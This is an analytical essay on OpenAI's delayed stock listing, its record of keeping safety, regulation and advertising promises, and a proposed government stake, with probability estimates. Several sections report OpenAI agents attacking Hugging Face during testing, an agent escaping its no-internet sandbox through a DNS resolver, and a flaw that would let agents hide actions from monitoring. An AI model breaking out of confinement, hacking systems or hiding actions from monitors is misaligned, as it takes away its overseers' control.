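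In the third quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion and Anthropic one of $567 million, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). The figures may not be strictly comparable, because Anthropic's comes from its prospectus and OpenAI's from press reports. But OpenAI's loss was nearly 24 times as large, so even a large error in the figures would still leave it well above Anthropic's. Anthropic had also overtaken OpenAI in quarterly revenue by August, before Altman gave his interview.

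Two companies are a small sample, and they differed in other ways. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so OpenAI had a more immediate safety problem to answer for. Altman may also have taken the danger more seriously than Amodei did when considering a listing.

The financial explanation also needs some care, because OpenAI was not about to run out of money. Radar Digital reports that it could burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The $85 billion total is less than the $122 billion investors committed in March, though they may not have paid it all at once. The difficulty was more likely how the accounts would look to new shareholders. A company that needed cash would have had a reason to list sooner, as PitchBook's title suggests.

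The $1 trillion valuation reportedly sought for OpenAI would let the existing owners keep more of the company than a lower one would. If OpenAI wanted to raise $85 billion, as SpaceX did, it would have to sell 10% of the company at $852 billion, its valuation after the March round, but only 8.5% at $1 trillion. The difference is worth about $15 billion to the existing shareholders, which is a sound reason to wait a few months.

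(Some reports put the March valuation at $730 billion. That is the same round before adding the $122 billion of new money.)

By November investors had bought shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation, and OpenAI still didn't list that year. So the simple theory that Altman was waiting only for a $1 trillion valuation looks wrong. A defender could answer that $11 billion buys less than 1% of the company, and that a price a few existing investors accept under pressure is weak evidence of what the public would pay. That is fair, but OpenAI had also raised its asking price to $1.5 trillion once someone offered $1.2 trillion. If the target moves whenever anyone gets near it, no price could refute the theory.

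Market conditions were a consideration in June, and they stayed unsettled into the autumn as war in Iran pushed up oil prices. Anthropic was still able to list, raising more than $100 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, though it had first hoped for $2 trillion. Unsettled markets can explain why a company with weak accounts waited, but the weak accounts would then be much of the reason for the delay.

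Avoiding disclosure is the hardest motive to test, because every company that delays a listing also delays publishing its accounts. OpenAI wrote in June that some things were easier as a private company, but didn't name them. Its filing was still confidential at the start of December, so outsiders had to rely on leaks for its results, while they could read Anthropic's in a prospectus.

Altman's safety explanation has a plausible mechanism. He told Fortune that OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". If a listed company held back a model, its share price could drop the same day, and shareholders might sue. But a listing would not by itself remove the nonprofit's powers over safety decisions, though it would make using them more painful.

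OpenAI also paused some training that summer and discussed an industry-wide slowdown, so Altman's concern was probably real. But the company reportedly plans to list in the first half of 2027, and nobody there has said what will have become safer by then. On this evidence, OpenAI's finances, and the price its shares would fetch as a result, were probably the main reason for not listing in 2026. Safety was probably a further reason that made the decision easier to make and announce.

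### What the order of events proves

The New York Times reported on 25 June that OpenAI was leaning towards a 2027 listing. The attack on Hugging Face came in July, Coxon resigned in September, and Altman gave his safety explanation three days after that. These later events cannot have caused a preference that OpenAI already had in June. Someone who knew only the June reports could have predicted, without any information about safety, that OpenAI would not list in 2026.

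Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, considered the safety fears valid but wondered whether it was easier to talk about an apocalyptic future than about present concerns. She did not conclude that safety was a pretext.

The dates don't settle the matter, because leaning towards a later listing is not the same as deciding on one. As late as 19 August, Friar was telling staff that a listing could come before 2027, so September's alarm may have turned a preference into a firm choice. But if people inside OpenAI still saw a 20% chance of a 2026 listing at the end of August, they already saw an 80% chance of no listing that year, and the September events can account for at most the remaining 20 percentage points.

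Altman wrote the staff message 17 days before the New York Times report, so he was linking the listing to the pace of AI before anyone had publicly accused him of needing an excuse. But a fast takeoff could be a financial reason to wait as well as a safety one. If Altman expected AI to start improving itself, he might also have expected OpenAI to become far more valuable, in which case selling shares beforehand would mean selling them cheaply. The message supports both explanations, and he may well have had both in mind.

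So far, the self-improvement clause in his message seems to have had little effect of its own. OpenAI reported in September that agents were speeding up its research, and outside forecasters shortened their timelines in November. By Altman's reasoning in June, these developments should have delayed the listing. The chance of a 2026 date disappeared, but the latest date hardly moved. "Within the next year" ran to 8 June 2027, and the reported timetable runs to the end of that month.

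### What a listing in 2027, or none, would show

A listing by early June 2027 would make Altman's message to staff correct, almost a year after he wrote it. That would be some reason to trust what he tells employees over what he says on podcasts. It would help less in explaining why OpenAI waited, since all five explanations allow for a listing once conditions improve. The circumstances of the listing would help more with that than its date.

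If OpenAI listed below $1.25 trillion, that would probably mean its need for money had outweighed its wish for a high price. If it listed in a rising market and no new safety arrangements had been made, it would be hard to argue that safety had been the obstacle. If it listed after a working agreement between the big labs, in a market no better than that of autumn 2026, that would be good evidence for Altman's account.

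If OpenAI has not listed its shares by the end of 2027, Friar's statement to staff will have been wrong. It was the clearest promise of a date that anyone at OpenAI made. Continued heavy losses would be the obvious explanation. But if the losses had narrowed and Anthropic's shares were doing well, staying private would be costly for OpenAI's owners, and it would be the strongest sign yet that Altman meant what he said about safety or self-improvement.

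A wish for secrecy could also keep OpenAI off the stock market, and the only difference visible from outside would be whether it published audited accounts, as a private company is free to do. If it did, nobody could say that it was hiding its finances.

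## Promises on safety, regulation and advertising that became costly to keep

Altman's safety explanation for the delayed listing is harder to accept because OpenAI has not usually kept its promises when doing so was against its interests. It has kept some, but it has abandoned others once they became inconvenient, and it made at least one that its own executives reportedly thought unrealistic.

### From licences to voluntary tests

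In May 2023, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI efforts above a certain level of capability. The agency would be able to take licences away, and independent auditors would check that companies met safety standards. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he said. One senator suggested that Altman might enforce the rules himself.

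Three years later, Altman took nearly the opposite position. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he urged Congress to reject proposals that would require federal approval before a model's release. He wanted lawmakers to give the Commerce Department more money for testing and more scientists who understand cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. President Trump had just asked companies to submit their models for up to 30 days of voluntary testing. Under Altman's plan, government scientists could not stop a model's release even if they concluded it was dangerous.

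OpenAI's lobbying was a better predictor of Altman's June 2026 request than his 2023 Senate testimony. The New Yorker, citing Time, reported that the company pressed the European Union in 2022 and 2023 to weaken a law that would have increased oversight of large AI companies. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill on mandatory safety testing, parts of which resembled what Altman had told the Senate he wanted. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be disastrous.

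Altman risked little when he testified in favour of licensing. Congress was not close to passing a licensing law, and critics pointed out that licences might burden small competitors more than OpenAI. By 2026 OpenAI had more to lose. If a new model would add 10% to the roughly $36 billion in revenue the company expected that year, a three-month wait for approval would cost it about $900 million. American rivals would face the same wait, but Chinese ones might not.

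Changed circumstances explain part of the shift. An agency without enough experts could delay safe models for months and still miss a dangerous one, so it makes sense to hire the scientists first. US officials also give more weight to competition with China than they did in 2023. But the danger Altman cited to justify licensing has grown. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. If the prospect of such models justified licensing, the case for it should be stronger now that one exists. Altman could clarify his position by saying whether he would accept a power to block releases once the Commerce Department has its scientists.

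The two proposals also cover different stages of a model's life cycle. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was still testing them, so a rule about public releases would not have applied. A licence for the whole effort, as Altman proposed in 2023, might have applied. *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that he welcomed a federal AI safety framework in September, but "framework" can mean either a licence or a voluntary test.

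### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", which the New Yorker estimated could be worth more than $1 billion. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, who later called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool".

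Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the magazine that it received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic. Researchers believed the company was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months, and both leaders left.

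No public figures show that OpenAI ever reached the promised amount of computing power. But the announcement spread the effort over four years, so a slow start did not by itself break the promise. The company also continued other alignment research, and some of the computing power used for that could arguably count towards the promised amount.

Because the pledge covered only computing capacity secured "to date", it shrank as a share of OpenAI's total each year. OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity in 2023, so the pledged fifth was about 0.04 gigawatts. That would have been about 7% of its capacity by the end of 2024 and about 2% by the end of 2025. Power is a crude measure of computing, and "secured" may have included capacity on order. Still, if OpenAI could not spare the chips in 2023, it could have provided them fairly easily later. It closed the team instead, which suggests that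 a temporary shortage was not the whole explanation.

In September 2026, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said the company had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing power from training towards safety, according to *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review interview. Even 5% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would be more than twice the amount originally pledged. Chen's claim is stronger than a promise because it describes something the company had already done. But outsiders can't check this figure either, and "safety" in 2026 includes watching OpenAI's own agents for break-ins, whereas the superalignment team worked on a longer-term research problem.

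### Advertising as a "last resort"

Altman told an audience at Harvard in May 2024 that he considered advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI's business model. He found the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would put advertisements in ChatGPT, and in February it began testing them on American adults using the free version or the cheapest subscription.

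OpenAI said it was introducing advertisements because many people want to use a lot of AI without paying for it. It promised to label the advertisements, to keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers and not to sell users' conversations to advertisers. Customers on its more expensive plans would not see advertisements.

By calling advertising a "last resort", Altman expressed reluctance but left open the possibility of using it. It is less clear whether OpenAI had run out of alternatives. In March 2026, a month after the advertising tests began, investors committed $122 billion to the company, so it could have waited. But it still needed a lasting source of revenue, and subscriptions had not come close to covering its costs. Without advertisements in ChatGPT, OpenAI would have been serving hundreds of millions of people for free while already making heavy losses.

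The remark therefore indicated fairly well that OpenAI would try subscriptions before advertising, but it was a bad guide to whether advertising would come at all. OpenAI's newer promise to keep advertisers from influencing answers is more specific, and has so far been easy to keep because the advertising business is young. It will be harder to keep if subscription growth slows and advertisers offer more money for influence.

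### Two pauses in training

OpenAI made a much more demanding promise in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. If a model reached the "Critical" threshold, the company would pause development to work out further safeguards. That commitment was triggered in the summer of 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face attack.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that this was the first time the company had paused development over safety. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI would not tell reporters when the slowdown began, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), though later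 accounts put the start in late July.

The safeguards soon failed. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. OpenAI paused training again (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

| What OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | When it restarted | Length |
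|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Late July | About two weeks later | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | By 18 August; exact date not given | 28 August | At least ten days |
| Training of its most capable models | Between 20 and 25 September | 1 October | 6 to 11 days |

These pauses delayed OpenAI's best models, but much of the company's work continued. During the first pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and customer products. When it restricted work on Astra in August, researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models.

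OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that investigating the attack had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing. OpenAI, with revenue of $36 billion a year, takes in $15 million in less than four hours. The experts' estimate excludes the delays, which probably cost much more, and permanent monitoring, which OpenAI expects to add about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

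Two facts suggest that the framework mattered, although the first pause could also have been ordinary damage control. OpenAI also held back some of Astra's training, even though Astra had played no part in the attack. And it kept the largest run on hold after the two weeks ended, while it ran smaller tests to gather evidence about how its models behaved.

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released the model to the public within days. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version could be stricter, but anyone who wants to judge the next pause against the old version will need a saved copy.

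The second pause is somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI announced its conditions for restarting before it restarted. It said it would first confirm that it had closed the gap, then do more "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to break its defences). Teams of AI agents tried to escape from their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company said it fixed. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October that training had restarted three weeks earlier.

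OpenAI itself judged whether it had met its conditions. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

By early October OpenAI had also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding a nearly finished product costs revenue more directly than delaying an experiment, and rivals can win customers in the meantime. Altman's claim that OpenAI will sometimes put safety ahead of business therefore has real support, although the known pauses lasted days or weeks.

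### Whether a pact followed

When Altman announced the first pause, he wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). By his own account, OpenAI did not need to wait for its rivals.

In the second week of September, Altman told staff that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work, Ma reported. He then hinted in an interview at a coordinated plan among AI companies (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). On 12 September, Amodei called for a slower pace and promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Altman backed the call that day and said OpenAI would match the promise on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call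 to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace. Lehane said OpenAI had already been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*.

By early December, no public agreement to slow frontier training had followed, and Altman was still calling for common limits on self-improving AI. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump as obstacles. Competition law is another, because rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Altman has said that companies would need antitrust exemptions even to discuss slowing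 down together. A company can still slow down alone, as OpenAI did for short periods.

OpenAI's 2018 charter committed it to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. According to Amodei's notes, reported in the New Yorker, OpenAI undermined this clause the following year by negotiating a deal that let Microsoft block mergers. People familiar with OpenAI's governing documents told the magazine that the charter no longer means much. The slowdown Altman discussed in 2026 would require less of OpenAI than the charter did, since every lab would slow down and keep its position relative to the others.

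### The White House accord

The nearest thing to a pact is an accord that technology executives, including Brockman, signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. The executives promised to police AI development themselves, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and does not commit the companies to slow down.

Altman called the Trump AI accord "a good start" and "much better than nothing", but said that in some sense it "has no real power", according to Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*. He expected social pressure to give it some force among the companies, and thought more would be necessary over time.

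On 3 December, Reuters reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. A company could technically keep these promises while changing very little, so the details will be more informative than the announcements.

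| Deadline | What would meet it | What would make it meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | OpenAI has a safety team and has hired an outside auditor | The team can stop a training run; the auditor can examine unreleased models and publish what it finds |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls exist | The public can read them, and at least one company has to change something to comply |

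OpenAI will probably meet the December deadline, because it has a good record on promises that require little sacrifice and that it can keep alone. It already had safety staff, so the team is a change only if it brings new powers or new people. If OpenAI doesn't name its auditor, outsiders will have trouble confirming that it hired one.

### Which harms Altman would accept

In October, Altman told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and the freedom it gives people. Three weeks earlier, Fortune had quoted him as saying that "we will not put the world in harm's way to get there". A distinction he drew in October mostly reconciles the two remarks, though together they look like a retreat. He would tolerate some hacks, scams and misuse, but not the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells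 Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*).

OpenAI had applied roughly that distinction when it released Astra the month before. In the company's tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden hacking work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards might have caught the 8.5% that Astra let through. OpenAI also set traps modelled on the Hugging Face attack, to see whether a model would break into surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol tried to in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. OpenAI released Astra knowing that people could sometimes misuse it, but having found no attempt at the behaviour that Altman considers unacceptable.

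This makes his October remarks unusually useful for predicting OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI will probably keep releasing models that carry some risk of misuse, and will be more willing to stop when its own agents escape. He also told Politico that having one lab hold the technology and share out the gains would be "a completely unacceptable trade-off", so OpenAI is likely to oppose rules that would greatly restrict public access. He said he still differed significantly with Anthropic on regulation. Anthropic replied that its proposed rules would cover only the most advanced systems.

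### The dispute over Altman's candour

When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said he "was not consistently candid in his communications" and gave no examples. The New Yorker later reviewed about seventy pages of memos that Sutskever had sent to fellow directors. In them, Sutskever accused Altman of misrepresenting facts to executives and the board, and of deceiving them about safety procedures.

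In December 2022, Altman assured directors that a safety panel had approved several features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and learned that the panel had not approved the most controversial features.

Altman was chief executive again within five days. The directors who left had demanded an outside inquiry, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that his conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board as a result. The inquiry did not settle whether the earlier directors were right about his candour, because an executive can mislead people without doing anything that requires dismissal.

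WilmerHale produced no written report. OpenAI published about 800 words acknowledging a "breakdown in trust", and the investigators orally briefed two new directors, Lawrence Summers and Bret Taylor. Six people close to the inquiry told the New Yorker that it seemed designed to limit transparency. Taylor called the inquiry "thorough and independent" and said the briefings made a written report unnecessary.

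The magazine's reporters interviewed more than a hundred people who knew how Altman did business, and most of them thought he had an exceptional will to power. The reporters also read Amodei's private notes. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quoted their description of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", but the reporters acknowledged that neither Amodei's notes nor Sutskever's memos contained a single conclusive piece of evidence. Both men now run companies that compete with OpenAI, which is a reason for caution, though Sutskever wrote his memos while he was still at OpenAI.

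Altman attributed some of the criticism to his habit of avoiding conflict, and said his commitments had shifted because the field changes quickly. Sue Yoon, a former director, did not consider him a "Machiavellian villain" but thought he could convince himself of whatever he was pitching. If Yoon is right, his statements could be sincere and still be unreliable predictions of what will happen.

Whether a leader is honest is a separate question from whether the company follows through. Altman may have fully intended to give the superalignment team the 20% of compute it was promised, even though Murati reportedly thought it impossible. Even a reader who considers him a habitual liar has good reason to believe that OpenAI paused its training, because an OpenAI safety lead publicly confirmed the second pause and the company had to explain the incident behind it.

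His candour matters most for claims about present facts that only insiders can see. Suppose a director thinks there is a 70% chance that a safety panel has approved a new feature, and Altman then says that it has. If he would never say so falsely, the director can be certain. If there is a 30% chance that he would say so even without approval, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.3, or 3.3, and the director's estimate should rise only to 89%. The remaining 11% is a large risk to accept on a safety question when the director, like Toner, can ask for the paperwork.

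## A full assessment of one proposal, the 5% government stake

In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares, with other leading AI companies doing the same. The shares would go into a public wealth fund, a state-run fund that holds assets for citizens. A transfer that large would leave a public record, so outsiders could check whether it happened without relying on Altman's word. They can also estimate its chances beforehand from what it would cost, who would have to agree, and how much evidence the news reports add.

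### What Altman proposed, and how firmly

Altman first pitched a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Semafor reported that he imagined a cross between the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, and Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that the government launched in July 2026.

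OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper proposed a version of this. Its fund would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay the returns to households (Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). The news site NOTUS revealed the private talks on 4 June, and President Trump confirmed them the next day. "It would be a beautiful thing," he told reporters (Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Later that month, he said of the American people that "it would make 'em rich" (Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*).

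Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed a one-time tax that would take 50% of the biggest AI companies' stock. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told Sanders he also wanted the public to own shares but could not support 50%.

The Financial Times attributed the 5% figure to two unnamed people. Reuters could not verify it, according to its story on GMA Network, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration a 5% stake, FT reports*. The proposal involved several companies and the government, and it was tentative. The Financial Times described the talks as "conceptual", and a source told Axios that they were "very preliminary". The size of the stake was also unsettled, since Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gave a range of 1% to 5%. OpenAI declined to comment.

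News of the idea seems to have stopped after the summer. By early December 2026 no company had announced a transfer, and the accord that executives signed with Trump in September was about self-regulation.

### What 5% is worth

At OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, 5% is worth $62.5 billion, up from $42.6 billion at the March valuation. To give a fund 5% of the company, OpenAI would have to issue new shares equal to 5/95, or about 5.3%, of its existing shares. Every other holder's percentage would shrink by a twentieth, so Microsoft's stake of about 25% would fall to 23.75%, which would cost it about $15.6 billion.

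The OpenAI Foundation would also lose 5% of its holding. A Financial Times article reposted by Awesome Capital (2026) put the foundation's funds, most of which it had not yet given out, at more than $200 billion, so the loss would be around $10 billion. Part of the gift to the public would come from a charity that already exists to benefit the public. Altman, who held no shares when OpenAI restructured, would lose little or nothing directly.

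The benefit to each citizen would be small. Sanders's office valued its fund at $7 trillion and thought it could pay every American $1,000 a year. For about 340 million Americans, that is just under 5% of the fund annually. At the same rate, the 5% stake in OpenAI, worth $62.5 billion, would pay each person about $9 a year. Adding 5% of Anthropic, worth $75 billion at its listing valuation, would raise that to about $20. OpenAI is also losing money and unlikely to pay dividends soon, so the fund would have to sell shares to pay anyone.

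The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that such a fund either rests on hype or is far too small to cover the damage AI will do. At today's prices, the fund does look far too small for that. If AI companies became ten times as valuable, the same shares would pay about $200 a year, which would be welcome but wouldn't replace anyone's salary.

### What OpenAI might get in return

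The other shareholders would break even if the gift raised OpenAI's value by about 5.3%, or roughly $66 billion. That threshold is a useful test of the claim that the company would be buying favours.

Quicker approval of new models would not be enough to recover $66 billion. If a three-month delay to an important model costs OpenAI about $900 million in revenue, the company would have to avoid more than seventy such delays.

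Faster access to energy could be worth more. In the spring, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $13 billion for each gigawatt of capacity it had at the end of 2025. At that rate, opening 10 gigawatts of data centres six months early might add $65 billion in sales if customers wanted that much, though only part would be profit. But states issue some of the necessary permits, as Texas did for Stargate's gas engines there.

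The most valuable thing OpenAI could get in return for the stake would be an implied promise of rescue. Deutscher cites a July report that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments. If OpenAI and its partners borrowed $665 billion, and lenders charged one percentage point less because they expected Washington to rescue OpenAI if it got into trouble, the borrowers would save $6.65 billion a year. That is about $66 billion over ten years, before allowing for the lower value of later savings. OpenAI would get only the part of its partners' savings that they passed on.

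Lenders might doubt that the government would rescue OpenAI, though. If the company collapsed, the government would lose shares worth $62.5 billion, which is a weak financial reason to take on obligations ten times as large. The political reason might be stronger if millions of households had watched their share of OpenAI grow. Lichtenberg called a public stake in companies that lose this much money "a bailout in a blazer", which would be fair if taxpayers bought the shares. But OpenAI has proposed to donate them, so the public would have no money at risk unless a later government chose to rescue the company.

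Goodwill is the hardest return to value, and the one that outsiders mention most. Investors told Axios that the idea looked like a public relations stunt or a "political move", though some shareholders might like it for that reason. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* suggests that a public stake could help validate AI companies' valuations before they list. A Forrester analyst quoted by Reuters said it could calm investors' fears of US regulation, but expected other countries to demand similar arrangements in exchange for access to their markets. If five of them each obtained 1%, OpenAI would give up 10% in total instead of 5%.

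The government might also want some control. To win approval for a merger, US Steel gave the government a "golden share", which lets it veto plant closures and certain other decisions. Nobody has reported that officials want one in OpenAI. A veto over where OpenAI builds or when it releases a model could cost the other shareholders more than giving up the 5% stake.

### Why the condition makes the offer cheap

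OpenAI wanted its rivals to give up similar stakes. Suppose it thought there was a 10% chance that they would all agree. A promise to give 5% only if they did would have an expected cost of $6.25 billion, a tenth of the cost of an unconditional gift. If OpenAI did have to give up the stake, its rivals would too, so it would not fall behind them. Any goodwill could come as soon as the proposal became public, even if the rivals refused.

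Other donors have made pledges without waiting for anyone else. In the same week as the 5% report, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said she would donate $320 million of her stock, about a fifth of the ordinary voting shares she owned or could buy, to Trump Accounts (Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts*). Michael and Susan Dell had pledged $6.25 billion, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s Gwynne Shotwell pledges $320M in stock to Trump Accounts*. Both sums are much smaller than the $62.5 billion that a 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth, but OpenAI could match the Dells' pledge with half a percent of its shares.

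The condition may be sincere. A company that gave away 5% alone would have less to offer its investors and employees than its competitors did. The public would also be better off with shares in several AI companies than with a large holding in one that might fail. And some people in the industry told the Financial Times in June that the most likely outcome was a voluntary contribution of small amounts of equity, led by OpenAI.

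### Whose consent it needs

| Who | What they would have to do | Last known position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group's board | Approve the share issue | No announced decision |
| OpenAI Foundation | Approve in writing, with some exceptions, if the shares carry votes in board elections | Unknown |
| Rival labs | Give similar stakes, if OpenAI keeps its condition | None had agreed by July |
| The administration | Choose a fund and accept the shares | Trump in favour, his cabinet divided on the method |
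| Congress | Probably pass a law | No law for such a stake |

Rivals may be the hardest to persuade. Anthropic was not taking part in the talks in June, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). It shares the aim of spreading the gains from AI, but has suggested a "digital dividend" paid for by taxes on the industry. Since November it has had public shareholders, who may object to a $75 billion gift. Directors at OpenAI and Anthropic can cite a stated public purpose to justify the gift, because both companies are public benefit corporations. Google's and Meta's directors would find it harder to justify.

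The administration had not decided where the shares would go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them in Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund (Mueller, 2026, *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies*). Bessent's plan faces a legal obstacle because the accounts may hold only broad US stock index funds, according to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* (2025). A donor can sell shares and give the cash instead, but OpenAI would find that difficult on this scale before it goes public.

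Lutnick's route needs a fund that can legally take the shares. Trump ordered work on a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) found no agreed legal mechanism for putting OpenAI's shares into such a fund. The government took its 9.9% of Intel by converting grants into shares under the CHIPS Act. Axios wrote that a deal with the AI labs would probably need an act of Congress.

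### An illustrative estimate

The illustrative probabilities below are for OpenAI transferring at least 4% of its shares, without payment, to a federal fund or accounts for the American public by 31 December 2027. A signed plan that OpenAI had not carried out by then would not count.

The starting estimate is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The administration already holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank, that Lichtenberg cites. This shows the administration is willing to own shares, but the count can't supply a base rate because it doesn't include deals that were considered and dropped. In the best-known cases, the company got something definite in return, such as a grant or approval for a merger. No one has put in writing anything OpenAI would get for its shares.

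The table updates that estimate with one piece of evidence at a time.

| Evidence | Probability if the transfer is coming | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | – | 10% |
| Reported private talks | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 18% |
| Trump's interest | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Dependence on rivals | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 14% |
| No public progress from July to early December | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 10% |

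In July, the calculation would have been

1/9 × 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1/6, or about 14%

The five months of silence since then lower the probability of the transfer back to 10%. The silence is only modest evidence against the transfer, because negotiators often keep quiet and the deadline is still a year away.

Doubling any one of the four ratios raises the final answer to 18%, and halving any one lowers it to 5%. Doubling all four raises it to 64%, and halving all four lowers it to 0.7%. Starting from 20% instead of 10% gives 20%, and starting from 5% gives 5%. So the estimate can support a statement such as "unlikely, but worth watching", but it is too rough for the difference between 10% and 14% to matter much.

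Multiplying the ratios also assumes that each piece of evidence adds something new, which is doubtful here. Trump expressed interest when reporters asked him about the same private talks, so his remarks partly repeat the evidence in the row above. If that overlap lowers the ratio for his remarks from 1.5 to 1.1, the answer falls to 7.5%. The negative evidence may overlap too. The talks may have gone quiet because rivals would not join, which the table already counts. Raising the ratio for silence to 0.9 to allow for this gives 13%.

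Multiplying the chances of each required step gives a similar result. Suppose there is a 60% chance that OpenAI still wants to make the gift. If it does, suppose there is a 40% chance that rivals join or OpenAI stops requiring them to, and if that also happens, a 40% chance that the government finds a legal route in time. The chance of all three is just under 10%. The agreement between the two methods is mildly reassuring, though the same person chose both sets of numbers.

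### What should change the estimate

OpenAI's public registration statement will probably be the best single piece of evidence. The company must publish it before listing, which it now expects to do in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes. A firm plan to give away 5% would matter a great deal to anyone buying shares, so leaving it out would be legally risky. Suppose there is a 70% chance of a mention if the transfer is coming by the end of the year, and a 2% chance if it is not. A mention would then raise the estimate from 10% to about 80%, and no mention would lower it to about 3%.

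Several other events should raise the estimate:

- Congress advances a bill, with Republican leaders' support, that lets a federal fund accept donated shares.
- A second large lab publicly agrees to give a stake of about the same size.
- OpenAI drops its condition, or gives a first instalment by itself.

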